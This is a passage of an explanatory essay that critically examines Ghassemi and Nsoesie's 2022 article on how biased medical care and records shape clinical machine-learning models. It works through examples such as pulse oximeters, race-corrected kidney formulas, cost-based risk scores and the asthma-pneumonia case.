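# Ghassemi and Nsoesie's "In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?"

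## What the article argues

*In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* is a short article on bias in medical data by Marzyeh Ghassemi and Elaine Okanyene Nsoesie, published in the journal *Patterns* on 14 January 2022. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. In medicine, those data are mostly records of ordinary care, such as measurements, diagnoses, drugs given and hospital bills. Ghassemi and Nsoesie argue that this care has long served some groups worse than others, that the data reflect this, and that a model built on them without further thought will perpetuate the unequal treatment.

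Ghassemi is a computer scientist at MIT who works on machine learning for health care. Nsoesie is a computational epidemiologist at Boston University who works on using data to reduce health inequity. They call their piece a perspective, a journal's term for an argued overview, and it contains no new data or experiments. Most of it presents examples from other people's studies of medical devices, treatments, diagnoses and interactions between doctors and patients. It then discusses what algorithms do with such data and gives some advice. The strength of its argument therefore depends on the studies it cites and the reasoning that connects them.

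The worry came out of Ghassemi's doctoral work at MIT, where she wrote several papers on predicting patients' outcomes from clinical data and judged the models by their average performance across all patients. She told Nadis (2022), in *The downside of machine learning in health care*, that near the end of her doctorate a member of her thesis committee asked whether she had ever checked how well the models worked for different groups of people. Jarvis (2024), in *Improving health, one machine learning system at a time*, identifies the questioner as Leo Celi, an MIT research scientist, who was asking about gender, type of insurance and self-reported race. When Ghassemi checked, she found that the models often did worse for particular groups, including Black women. This surprised her, because she had not realised that health disparities "would translate directly to model disparities".

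Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019) reported a similar check in *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* They trained a model on the written notes from 25,879 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital to predict which patients would die there. The model did well on average. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 84 percent of the time. But it made more errors on women than on men, and many more on patients with public insurance than on those with private insurance. The team also predicted which psychiatric patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, and those predictions were worse for the privately insured. *Peeking into a black box* (2022), which tested another model for predicting hospital deaths, found worse predictions for Black patients and for patients on Medicaid (the US public insurance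 for people on low incomes), but no gap by gender.

So gaps are common, but the disadvantaged group changes from task to task. We also can't tell what caused a gap from the gap alone. In both of the 2019 tasks, the insurance group with more errors was also the one in which the outcome was more common. If hardly anyone in a group dies, a model can make very few errors about that group by predicting that everyone will live.

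### How a model learns from hospital records

Medical machine learning usually relies on electronic health records, the digital files of patients' measurements, notes, diagnoses, treatments and bills. *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) reports that 97 percent of nonfederal acute care hospitals in the United States had a certified electronic health record system by 2014, which partly explains why these records are used so often.

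*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) describes a typical model, which estimates whether a patient on a general medical ward will die in hospital within 14 days. It was developed with the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in the Toronto area. The inputs to a model like this are the information in the patient's record so far. The label is the recorded answer that the model has to predict, here whether the patient died in those 14 days. During training, the program makes an estimate for each past patient, a formula called the loss function measures how far the estimate is from the label, and the program adjusts its internal numbers to shrink the difference. Computer scientists call this supervised learning, because the labels show the program what it should have predicted. The developers then test the finished model on patients they kept out of the training. If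 it does well enough, a hospital can use it to make predictions for new patients, whose outcomes are not yet known.

The loss function compares the model's estimate with the label, not with the patient's actual state, which is the ground truth. Labels for death almost always match the ground truth, but labels for diagnoses often don't. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* that a billing code for pneumonia can mean that a doctor screened the patient for pneumonia and found none. Dementia often goes undetected, so many people who have it are in effect labeled as not having it.

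A modest number of wrong entries can greatly affect a study's results. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared the results of a simple search of electronic records with those of a pneumonia study for which they knew the right answers. The search came close overall, but errors in a minority of cases shifted the death rate substantially.

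Sometimes the ground truth is unsettled. Acute kidney injury has two recent definitions, and a patient's label can depend on which one the researcher picks. Ghassemi told Nadis that in object recognition practically everyone agrees that a dog is a dog, but that doctors with the same training often disagree about a diagnosis.

Against this background Ghassemi and Nsoesie list three things that researchers in their field, themselves included, have sometimes taken for granted:

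- The diagnoses in the record are accurate, so a model can use them as labels.
- The readings from medical devices are accurate, so a model can use them as inputs.
- The treatments in the record were appropriate, expert and unbiased care, so a model can learn to imitate them.

Each assumption causes a different problem when it fails. If a diagnosis is wrong, the model learns a wrong answer. If a reading is wrong, the model gets a false description of the patient during training, and again in clinical use if the hospital still uses the same device. A treatment label can correctly record that a doctor withheld a drug, but the model then learns what doctors did, when its users may have wanted to know what doctors should have done. Ghassemi and colleagues had already warned in 2018 against treating clinicians' behaviour as the right answer. In the 2022 article, Ghassemi and Nsoesie mainly argue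 that the errors differ by race, sex and income.

### From biased care to biased models

Ghassemi and Nsoesie do not set out their argument in numbered steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Medical care is biased against some groups.
2. Medical records are a product of that care.
3. Models fit the records.
4. Models will therefore repeat the bias or make it worse.
5. The output of a computer looks objective, which makes the fault harder to see.

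The article makes the empirical claim that care is biased and supports it with many examples, from oximeters that misread darker skin to heart drugs that doctors prescribe less often to women. Some of the examples are much stronger than others.

The claim that records are a product of care is also empirical, and hard to dispute. Hospitals keep records to treat patients and get paid, and a blood test appears in the file only because somebody decided to order it. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2020) cites a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patient's physiology did. Later work has traced how social bias enters the records. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* (2025) examined how clinics, data scientists and health departments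 handle the records of people with HIV, and found bias entering at every stage. For instance, some clinicians felt uncomfortable asking patients about their social circumstances, and those who did ask wrote down the answers in different ways.

That models fit the records needs no evidence, since fitting them is what training consists of.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is an inference. The earlier steps establish that a model *can* reproduce biased care, but whether a given model does so depends on its label and on where the bias is in the record. For a model to make the bias worse, there must also be some reason why its decisions would be more unequal than the doctors' were. Ghassemi and Nsoesie vary in how strongly they state the inference. In one place they write that algorithms trained on such data "will replicate or exacerbate these biases", and in another that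 the problems are "likely to be repeated or worsened". The weaker wording fits their evidence better. They cite real algorithms that went wrong, including one that judged patients' needs by their medical costs and one that predicted missed appointments. Such cases prove that this happens, but not that it always will. Chen and colleagues, including Ghassemi, had allowed in 2020 that models might also help to reduce known biases in care.

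The last step in the argument is a claim about psychology. Ghassemi and Nsoesie warn that human experts will be "hard-pressed to understand, audit, and address such biases". Ghassemi made the same point to Nadis, saying that the products of machine learning come with "the sheen of objectivity". On this view, it is easier to discount the advice of one inept or racist doctor than to find the faulty entries in a mass of data fed to a computer.

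The article cites no experiment on this point, but Ghassemi's group later tested part of it. In *Just Following AI Orders*, participants read about mental health emergencies and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Without advice, their decisions showed no racial bias. When a biased algorithm told them what to do, both clinicians and non-experts chose the police more often for African-American people. According to MIT's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, the effect depended largely on how the algorithm framed its advice.

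This is decent evidence that people with no detectable bias of their own will act on a biased recommendation. It doesn't show that they would have resisted the same recommendation from a colleague, which the comparison with the racist doctor requires. Models can also be checked in a way that doctors rarely are. Anyone with the data can run a model over thousands of patients and count its errors for each group, which is how Ghassemi found the gaps in her own models. Chen and colleagues observed in the 2020 review that no external body audits the performance of clinical staff.

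### What counts as bias, and which algorithms

Ghassemi and Nsoesie define bias as "systemic neglect, stereotypes, and beliefs and actions that create or promote health disparities". The definition is about people and institutions, and whether something counts as bias depends on its consequences. In the 2019 intensive-care study, Ghassemi and her co-authors had used the word to mean a difference between groups in a model's error rate, which a computer can calculate.

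A model can be biased in one of these senses but not the other. The Toronto model was noticeably worse at ranking patients in a category made up mostly of people in palliative care than at ranking patients with heart and circulatory disease, probably for reasons other than neglect or stereotypes. A model can also have equal error rates and still be biased in the 2022 sense, because researchers count its errors against the labels. If doctors miss a disease in half of the women who have it, the labels record those women as not having it, and a model that misses the same women is scored as correct.

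The broad definition lets Ghassemi and Nsoesie use one word for both badly calibrated devices and prejudiced doctors. A device has no beliefs, but a manufacturer that tested it almost entirely on light-skinned people may well be guilty of neglect. But the definition gives researchers nothing to measure. Ghassemi and Nsoesie seem aware of this, since towards the end they refer readers to the causal inference literature for formal definitions.

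Ghassemi and Nsoesie also limit their argument to algorithms that form part of a device, a diagnosis or a treatment decision, and leave out cases in which an algorithm makes up one of these by itself. The article therefore covers a program that gives a doctor a risk score, but not one that diagnoses patients with no clinician involved. In the cases it covers, a person usually stands between the output and the patient, so it matters a great deal to the argument whether that person can tell when the output is wrong.

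### Two readings of the title

The title can be read as making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that medical records are so distorted that no model can learn anything real from them. The weak claim is that models don't learn anything real from these records by default, so researchers have to make a deliberate effort to get real results.

The article as a whole makes sense only on the weak reading, although a few sentences lean towards the strong one. In those, Ghassemi and Nsoesie call deference to algorithms "dangerous" and see "no simple solutions". But they also write that bias in health care "forbids naive applications", which leaves room for applications that are not naive. They give advice to the people who build and use these systems, which would be pointless if the task were impossible. Near the end, they say that by acknowledging how uncertain labels are, researchers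 "can progress past the limitations of past research".

Ghassemi was blunter in the interview with Nadis, which MIT published about two weeks after the article. "The problem is not machine learning itself," she said. "It's people." She thought that careful use of the technology could improve care and perhaps reduce inequities, and said the paper was not meant to discourage technologists from working in medicine. She even hoped to take data from the best-performing doctors and share it with doctors who have less training, which suggests she thought medical data could hold something real. The interview is with Ghassemi alone, so Nsoesie's position has to be inferred from the article, which supports the same reading. Ghassemi's later work also supports it. Her 2024 fellowship project, as Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes it, aims to remove biased or misleading information from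 health data before training.

Even the weak reading is slightly too strong if taken literally. Nobody had corrected the 2019 intensive-care model for bias, yet it still ranked patients by risk fairly well, so what it learned from the notes had a good deal to do with who was dying. Its average score didn't show that it made more errors for women and publicly insured patients. By default, a medical model probably learns some mixture of the illness and the care, and its developers won't know the proportions until they check.

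## How biased care enters the medical record

Ghassemi and Nsoesie take their examples from four parts of medicine: devices, interventions such as drugs and risk scores, diagnoses, and encounters between patients and staff. In each, something other than the patient's illness can change what the hospital records. Most examples get only a sentence or two, and the original studies support some much better than others.

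### Devices: the pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter clips onto a patient's fingertip and estimates oxygen saturation, the share of hemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. According to Sleep Review, it shines red and infrared light through the finger and compares how much of each the finger absorbs. Hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than hemoglobin without it, so the ratio of red to infrared absorption changes with the oxygen level.

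Skin, bone and veins absorb light too. To pick out the arterial blood, the device relies on the pulse, since each heartbeat pushes a little extra blood into the finger and the absorption rises and falls with it. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC). It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

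Manufacturers work out the relationship between R and oxygen saturation by experiment, because no simple law of physics converts R into an accurate saturation in a real finger. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers record R and measure the true saturation in blood samples. The calibration curve is drawn through these points. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25R, so an R of 1 gives 85 percent. Researchers can't safely lower volunteers' saturation very far, and Aoki, Barrant and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*, note that manufacturers usually extrapolate the curve below the lowest saturation tested.

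Skin colour doesn't cancel out completely, though in theory it should because the pigment melanin doesn't pulse. One likely reason is that the red light covers a narrow band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. This slightly changes the light that gets through dark skin, so blood with the same oxygen can give a lower R. If R comes out as 0.9 when it should be 1, the formula gives 87.5 percent for a patient whose true saturation is 85 percent. The review *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* includes a simulation in which the width of the band affected how biased the device was. A curve made with light-skinned volunteers includes the effect of their skin, so people with darker skin get readings that are too high.

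Ghassemi and Nsoesie support their claim with a 2007 laboratory study by Feiner and colleagues, who compared several oximeters on volunteers with light and dark skin. The overestimate was greatest below 80 percent saturation. Feiner's group inferred from 20 years of testing oximeters that most "have probably been calibrated using light-skinned individuals". The article reports the study fairly, but a patient below 80 percent is seriously ill, and even a reading several points too high would usually alarm the staff. Whether oximeters make sick patients look well matters more for hospital records.

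A better study for this purpose had come out 13 months before the article, which doesn't cite it. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients who were receiving extra oxygen. Physician's Weekly (2021) reports that the study included 1,609 patients from the University of Michigan and 8,392 from several other hospitals, with about 48,000 pairs of measurements in all. The team looked at oximeter readings between 92 and 96 percent, which most doctors would find acceptable, and counted how often the blood sample showed less than 88 percent. According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), a University of Washington group, this happened in 12 percent of the measurements from Black patients and 4 percent of those from white patients in the Michigan group, and in 17 percent and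 6 percent in the other group.

Later evidence mostly agrees, with some exceptions. A 2024 systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that missed low oxygen is likely more common in Black patients, but found too few comparable studies to determine what harm follows. The size of the error also depends on the device. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists an older study of 152 people in which one brand of oximeter was more accurate for Black patients. In *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, Barker and Wilson (2022) tested a model that Masimo had calibrated on nearly equal numbers of dark- and light-skinned people. In 75 healthy volunteers, the average error was −0.20 points for Black participants and −0.05 for white ones. Both researchers are executives at Masimo, and healthy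 volunteers are easier to measure than hospital patients. If the result is right, though, it suggests that better calibration can remove most of the error.

A wrong oximeter reading can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. Doctors grade sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly falters at night, partly by counting the episodes with a large enough drop in measured oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes work by Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, who identified episodes from airflow alone and then checked how many came with the 4-point drop that one standard rule requires. In two large US studies, the share was 21 and 20 percent lower in Black participants than in white ones. The team found no comparable gap when they scored severity by the heart's response instead. They had no blood samples to confirm that the oximeters were at fault, but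 the pattern fits a device that reads too high when oxygen is low, which makes drops look smaller. A model trained on oximeter-based severity scores would have label bias even if its inputs included no oximeter readings.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has known about the problem since at least 2013, when it recommended that manufacturers test each oximeter on at least two people with dark skin, or 15 percent of the participants if that was more. A team led by Kadija Ferryman at Johns Hopkins later searched 767 of the agency's public clearance summaries for words about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reports that such words appeared in 4.1 percent of the summaries from before 2013 and 25 percent of those from 2016 onwards. Some manufacturers may have done the tests without mentioning them in the summary, but the recommendation evidently had a limited effect.

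The FDA proposed much stricter tests in a draft dated 7 January 2025, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. Each test would include at least 150 healthy participants, with at least a quarter in each of three bands of skin tone, and at least 3,000 paired readings from the device and from blood. The draft isn't final and, like its predecessor, isn't binding. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reported in October 2026 that finishing the draft was a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, meaning the agency will publish the final version if resources permit.

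### Interventions: race in clinical formulas

Many clinical formulas contain a race correction, a term that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. Ghassemi and Nsoesie describe the case of the legal scholar Patricia Williams, who said that an algorithm for bone-disease care would give no recommendation while her hospital record listed her as Black. When the entry changed to white, the program continued to questions about broken bones and family history.

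The best-known race correction was in the formula for kidney function. The article cites two studies of this correction but doesn't describe it. Muscles release a waste product called creatinine, which the kidneys filter out of the blood, so a high level suggests the kidneys are working badly. The formula that many US laboratories used from 2009 estimated the filtration rate from creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

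If the formula estimated a non-Black patient's kidney function at 55, it gave 64 for a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. A result that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. The higher estimate made the Black patient's kidneys look healthier, so that patient might have to get sicker before receiving a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list.

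The developers added the multiplier because Black participants in their data had more creatinine on average than others whose kidneys filtered equally well. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle. Ghassemi and Nsoesie give this as an example of the "unproven assumptions" that researchers should question. Even if it were true on average, it would be little help in judging how much muscle a particular patient has.

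In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a replacement formula that its developers had fitted without using race. The new formula still makes errors, tending to give results slightly too low for Black patients and slightly too high for everyone else. The developers reduced these errors by adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle.

Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson argued in *PNAS* in 2024 that leaving race out of a model isn't always better, because the other inputs may be less reliable for one group. They used data on about 78,000 American adults to predict colorectal cancer. Family history, a standard risk factor, predicted cancer less well in Black participants, perhaps because their family histories were less complete. If a relative's cancer went undiagnosed, or the patient never heard about it, the record shows no family history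 and understates the patient's risk. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

The same reasoning applies to oximeters. Given the Michigan results, a reading of 94 percent is less reassuring for a Black patient than for a white one, and a model without information about race or skin colour can't adjust for that.

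Critics of the kidney formula are right that a race term can present a doubtful idea about biology as a fact and can delay care for people who are already badly served. Zink and her co-authors are also right that a model without race isn't automatically fair when the data are worse for one group. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because race stood in for muscle in the kidney formula, which doctors can get around with another blood test, but for missing information that nobody could easily recover in the cancer model. Decisions about a race term should therefore consider what it stands in for, whether someone could measure that directly, and who gains or loses care in the meantime. Ghassemi and Nsoesie warn against formulas that encode race, but they also write that adding or removing a patient's details won't automatically produce unbiased results.

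### Drug doses and red hair

Two other examples in the article are less precise. Ghassemi and Nsoesie write that women often have more of a drug in their blood than men after the same dose, and suggest that this may help explain why women had the worse side effects in "more than 90% of adverse drug event cases". The percentage is a share of drugs, though "cases" could be read as patients. It comes from a 2020 review of 86 drugs by Zucker and Prendergast, and applies only to those that reach higher levels in women and have known differences in side effects between women and men. Nearly all of these drugs caused side effects more often in women. This is a good reason to reconsider doses, but it doesn't show how often women in general fare worse.

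The article also says that red-haired people need more anesthetic than dark-haired people. This claim comes from a 2004 experiment by Liem and colleagues, in which ten red-haired women needed about a fifth more of one anesthetic gas than ten dark-haired women. Later studies of several hundred surgical patients found no meaningful difference. The original result may hold for that gas under laboratory conditions, but it's weak support for a general claim about anesthesia. Even if the general claim were well supported, it would be an odd example of bias, since nobody suggests that anesthetists neglect redheads.

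### Diagnoses: what doctors learn to recognise

For diagnoses, Ghassemi and Nsoesie point to dermatology, where only 4 to 18 percent of textbook images show darker skin. The range comes from a 2021 study by Adelekun and colleagues and reflects differences between books. Redness can be much harder to see on dark skin, so a doctor trained on pictures of pale skin may well miss a rash. If so, the diagnosis will be missing from the record and from any labels taken from it.

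The percentages come from counting pictures in the books, so they can't show how often the shortage leads doctors to miss a diagnosis. Ghassemi and Nsoesie say only that it "can lead to serious underdiagnosis", which is reasonable.

### Encounters: chest pain on film

In their evidence on encounters, Ghassemi and Nsoesie write that doctors were "much less likely" to recommend cardiac catheterization to Black patients than to white patients with equivalent files. In this procedure, a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels to look for blockages. The study is the most famous in the article, but "much less likely" is the article's clearest overstatement.

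The source is *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999). The researchers filmed eight actors as patients with chest pain, one for each combination of race (Black or white), sex and age (55 or 70). The actors wore identical gowns and used the same scripts and hand movements. At two medical conferences, 720 primary care doctors each watched one randomly assigned film, read the patient's test results and decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization. The doctors didn't know the study was about race and sex. Because the patients were otherwise the same on paper, the illness, insurance or the patient's wishes could not easily explain a difference in referrals.

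The doctors referred 90.6 percent of white patients and 84.7 percent of Black patients. The rates for men and women were also 90.6 and 84.7 percent, respectively. Schulman and colleagues reported both gaps as an odds ratio of 0.6, which much of the press took to mean that Black people and women were 40 percent less likely to be referred.

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

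- White patients: 90.6 / 9.4 = 9.6
- Black patients: 84.7 / 15.3 = 5.5
- Odds ratio: 5.5 / 9.6 = 0.57, or about 0.6

The ratio of the referral rates is 84.7 / 90.6, or 0.93, so Black patients were 7 percent less likely to be referred. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates when an event is rare, but differs greatly from it when the event happens nine times in ten.

Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch explained this a few months later in a critique in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They also pointed out that the averages obscured which patients were referred less often. Doctors referred about 91 percent of white men, white women and Black men, but only about 79 percent of Black women. A July 1999 news summary, California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, quotes the critique as finding "a potential bias only against black women, not all black patients". Schulman's team had reported the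 same pattern, though their abstract also gave a general result for Black patients.

The finding isn't trivial even after the critique, because doctors failed to refer 21 percent of the Black women, more than twice the 9 percent for white men. But the estimate for Black women rests on how 180 doctors responded to two actresses. The team got the same result after adjusting for how the doctors rated each patient's personality, but something about the two performances could still have affected referrals. The evidence that Black women differed from the other groups in this way was also borderline (P = 0.06). With only 180 doctors in each group, the experiment couldn't rule out a moderate gap for Black men or white women.

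The article's sentence misstates the size of the effect and is too broad about whom it affected. The experiment supports the narrower claim that doctors referred Black women less often than white men with the same symptoms and test results.

The gap is wider in studies of real patients, but harder to explain. California Healthline's *Doctor's Race Unrelated to Disparities in Cardiac Care* describes a Yale study of nearly 40,000 older Americans who had heart attacks in 1994 and 1995. Among patients of white doctors, 45.7 percent of white patients and 38.4 percent of Black patients had a catheterization within 60 days. Among patients of Black doctors, the figures were 49.6 and 38.2 percent. The cardiologist Harlan Krumholz, one of the researchers, concluded that whatever accounts for the difference "is likely to be pervasive throughout the system". The *New York Times* reported that doctors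 of both races referred white patients 40 percent more often. That figure was probably another odds ratio; the actual rate for white patients was 19 percent higher with white doctors and 30 percent higher with Black doctors.

*Racial differences in cardiac catheterization as a function of patients' beliefs*, a study of patients in the US veterans' health system, found that patients' preferences were unlikely to be the source of the gap. Differences in how doctors judged the importance of the procedure and the likelihood of heart disease seemed to account for more of it.

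The Yale team also found that Black patients survived as well as white patients over the next three years, which may mean that some of the white patients had procedures they didn't need. A researcher who wants to correct biased treatment data might use the care of white patients as the standard. If that care was excessive, a model trained on the corrected data would recommend too many procedures for everyone.

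### Different faults, different remedies

Ghassemi and Nsoesie define bias broadly enough to cover all of these examples, which include at least three different things. A doctor who refers a Black woman less readily than a white man with the same test results may be discriminating. An oximeter that misreads dark skin is badly designed, whatever its makers believed. If women clear a drug more slowly than men, the difference is biological and does harm only when doctors ignore it.

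Saif Rathore and Krumholz had made a similar complaint about research on racial differences in care in *Differences, Disparities, and Biases*. They observe that researchers use terms ranging from "variations" to "bias" that imply different causes and remedies. They propose judging differences by whether people with equal clinical need get equal treatment. By that standard, a gap in treatment rates alone isn't evidence of bias, because the groups' needs may differ.

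These biases need different remedies. An oximeter needs better calibration, and training doctors to notice their prejudices won't fix it. Giving everyone the same drug dose is equal treatment in a sense, but it causes the problem with women's side effects, so the remedy is to adjust the dose. Where doctors' decisions are discriminatory, hospitals have to change them, and researchers shouldn't use them as labels for what a model should recommend.

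Some cases have mixed causes. The oximeter problem starts with natural variation in skin colour, becomes a design fault when manufacturers test mainly on light skin, and arguably becomes neglect when they continue to do so after decades of warnings. Researchers have measured the catheterization gap many times but haven't settled how much of it is due to discrimination, so they can't yet say how far changing doctors' behaviour would narrow it.

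## How a model learns the care instead of the illness

Missed diagnoses can end up in a model's predictions even if nobody makes a programming mistake. In an invented example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 patients, and 200 people in each group have a certain disease. Doctors find and record 90 percent of the cases in group A but only 60 percent in group B. They never record the disease in someone who doesn't have it.

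The recorded rate is the true rate times the detection rate:

- Group A: 20% × 90% = 18%
- Group B: 20% × 60% = 12%

A developer then trains a model on these labels, with the patient's group as the only useful input. The model will therefore predict a risk of 18 percent for group A and 12 percent for group B, although the real risk is 20 percent in both. If the hospital offers follow-up to patients with a predicted risk above 14 percent, everyone in group A gets it and nobody in group B does. The doctors, by contrast, found 60 percent of the cases in group B. A model can make a bias worse in this way when a cut-off turns a moderate difference in the records into a complete difference in follow-up.

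The developer would have trouble noticing the problem, even by checking each group separately, because 18 percent of new group A patients and 12 percent of new group B patients at the same hospital will have the diagnosis on file, just as the model predicted. More data of the same kind would only make the 12 percent estimate more precise.

The model doesn't always reproduce the bias. If nothing in the data distinguishes the groups, it learns from 300 recorded cases among 2,000 patients and gives everyone a risk of 15 percent. That is still too low, but equally so for both groups, and everyone gets the follow-up.

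Unequal testing is one cause of such labels. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that researchers often take labels from test results and count untested patients as healthy. Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are trained on labels like these. Researchers include untested patients because a model trained only on tested patients may not work for anyone else. But if doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, they miss more of that group's cases. A model trained on the resulting labels may underestimate the group's risk, and doctors who rely on it will continue to test that group too little.

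Chang and colleagues also prove that unequal testing causes no gap in performance between groups if the groups have the same mix of recorded features and those features imply the same risk in both. They consider these conditions unlikely in practice. They also study a case where the features imply the same risk but one group has more high-risk patients. Under some simplifying assumptions, undertesting the lower-risk group then causes no gap, so the worry is about higher-risk groups that still get fewer tests.

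### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm used a proxy label for need, each patient's medical costs in the following year. Cost was a plausible choice because sicker patients cost more on average and the extra help was partly meant to save money.

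The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital and compared them with the patients' later costs and health. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so the algorithm looked fair when judged by its label, cost. But the Black patients were sicker. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

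Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicted costs correctly had to underestimate how sick Black patients were, even though race was not among its inputs.

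Of the patients whom the hospital in the study automatically put forward, 17.7 percent were Black, and the researchers calculated that removing the bias would raise this to 46.5 percent. They got the second figure from a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation measures the size of the disparity, but no actual model selected patients that way. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group if the label was total cost and 26.7 percent if it was the number of active chronic conditions.

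So changing the label but not the inputs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84 percent.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health because it comes from recorded diagnoses. If doctors miss more disease in Black patients, the count understates how sick they are. The team partly dealt with this by looking at blood pressure and laboratory results, which also showed Black patients to be sicker at the same score.

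Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. If the doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 percent, and if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health, it would have been 26.9 percent.

### Why removing personal details wasn't enough

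Ghassemi and Nsoesie also discuss a tool from Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems, which estimates how likely a patient is to miss an appointment. Clinics can use such estimates to book a second patient into the same slot. If both turn up, the doctor has to see them in the time meant for one.

Murray and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, examined the tool before using it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, its inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The team rebuilt the model without personal details but found that this didn't solve the problem, because the model still used patients' earlier missed appointments. People who can't get time off work miss more appointments, so their history partly reflects their income. The Regulatory Review's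 *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) describes a possible vicious cycle in which double-booking leads low-income patients to miss more appointments, which leads to more double-booking.

The labels in this example were accurate, since the patients had missed their appointments. The harm depends on what the clinic does with the prediction. The clinic could double-book a patient with a high score or offer that patient a ride.

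Ghassemi and Nsoesie favour helping the patient. They write that targeted help "such as housing, transportation, or child care assistance" reduced no-shows by an average of 9 percent across 12 clinics, and that solutions to algorithmic bias sometimes "lie beyond the algorithm". The 9 percent comes from Murray's team, but Becker's Hospital Review attributes it only to "patient-positive interventions" and doesn't mention housing, transport or childcare. The team compared the clinics with their own results a year earlier, so something else may have caused part of the fall. If the figure is a relative change, as the wording suggests, a no-show rate of 20 percent would fall to about 18. The solution also lay partly in the algorithm, because the clinics used a revised model to decide whom to help.

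### When the outcomes are right

Death is one of the most reliable labels in medicine, but a model that predicts deaths correctly can still be dangerous to follow. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) recounts an example from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, worked on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital.

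Caruana's model predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

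Doctors suggested that intensive care was the likely reason. They knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent patients with both straight there, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit, it might have sent asthma patients home because earlier ones had done so well in intensive care.

Tal, a philosopher of science at McGill University, argues that doctors choosing a treatment usually need counterfactual predictions, which estimate what would happen under a different decision. The records showed how many asthma patients died when they got extra care, but the doctors needed to know how many would die if every patient got the same care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. More data from the same hospital wouldn't have exposed it, because the hospital would have kept giving asthma patients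 extra care.

A better label can't fully solve this problem either, since nobody can record the result of a treatment that a patient didn't get. Researchers have to estimate that result using assumptions about why doctors treated some patients differently. If hardly any asthma patients went home, the estimate depends heavily on those assumptions.

Tal is probably right about treatment decisions, but models have other uses. A model of actual outcomes can help a manager predict how many beds the hospital will need next week, because that depends on what happens under the usual care. Caruana's asthma example also shows that the problem is wider than Ghassemi and Nsoesie's argument suggests. They are concerned with biased care, but Caruana's data were misleading because the doctors had treated asthma patients well.

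### Predicting pain instead of the doctor's grade

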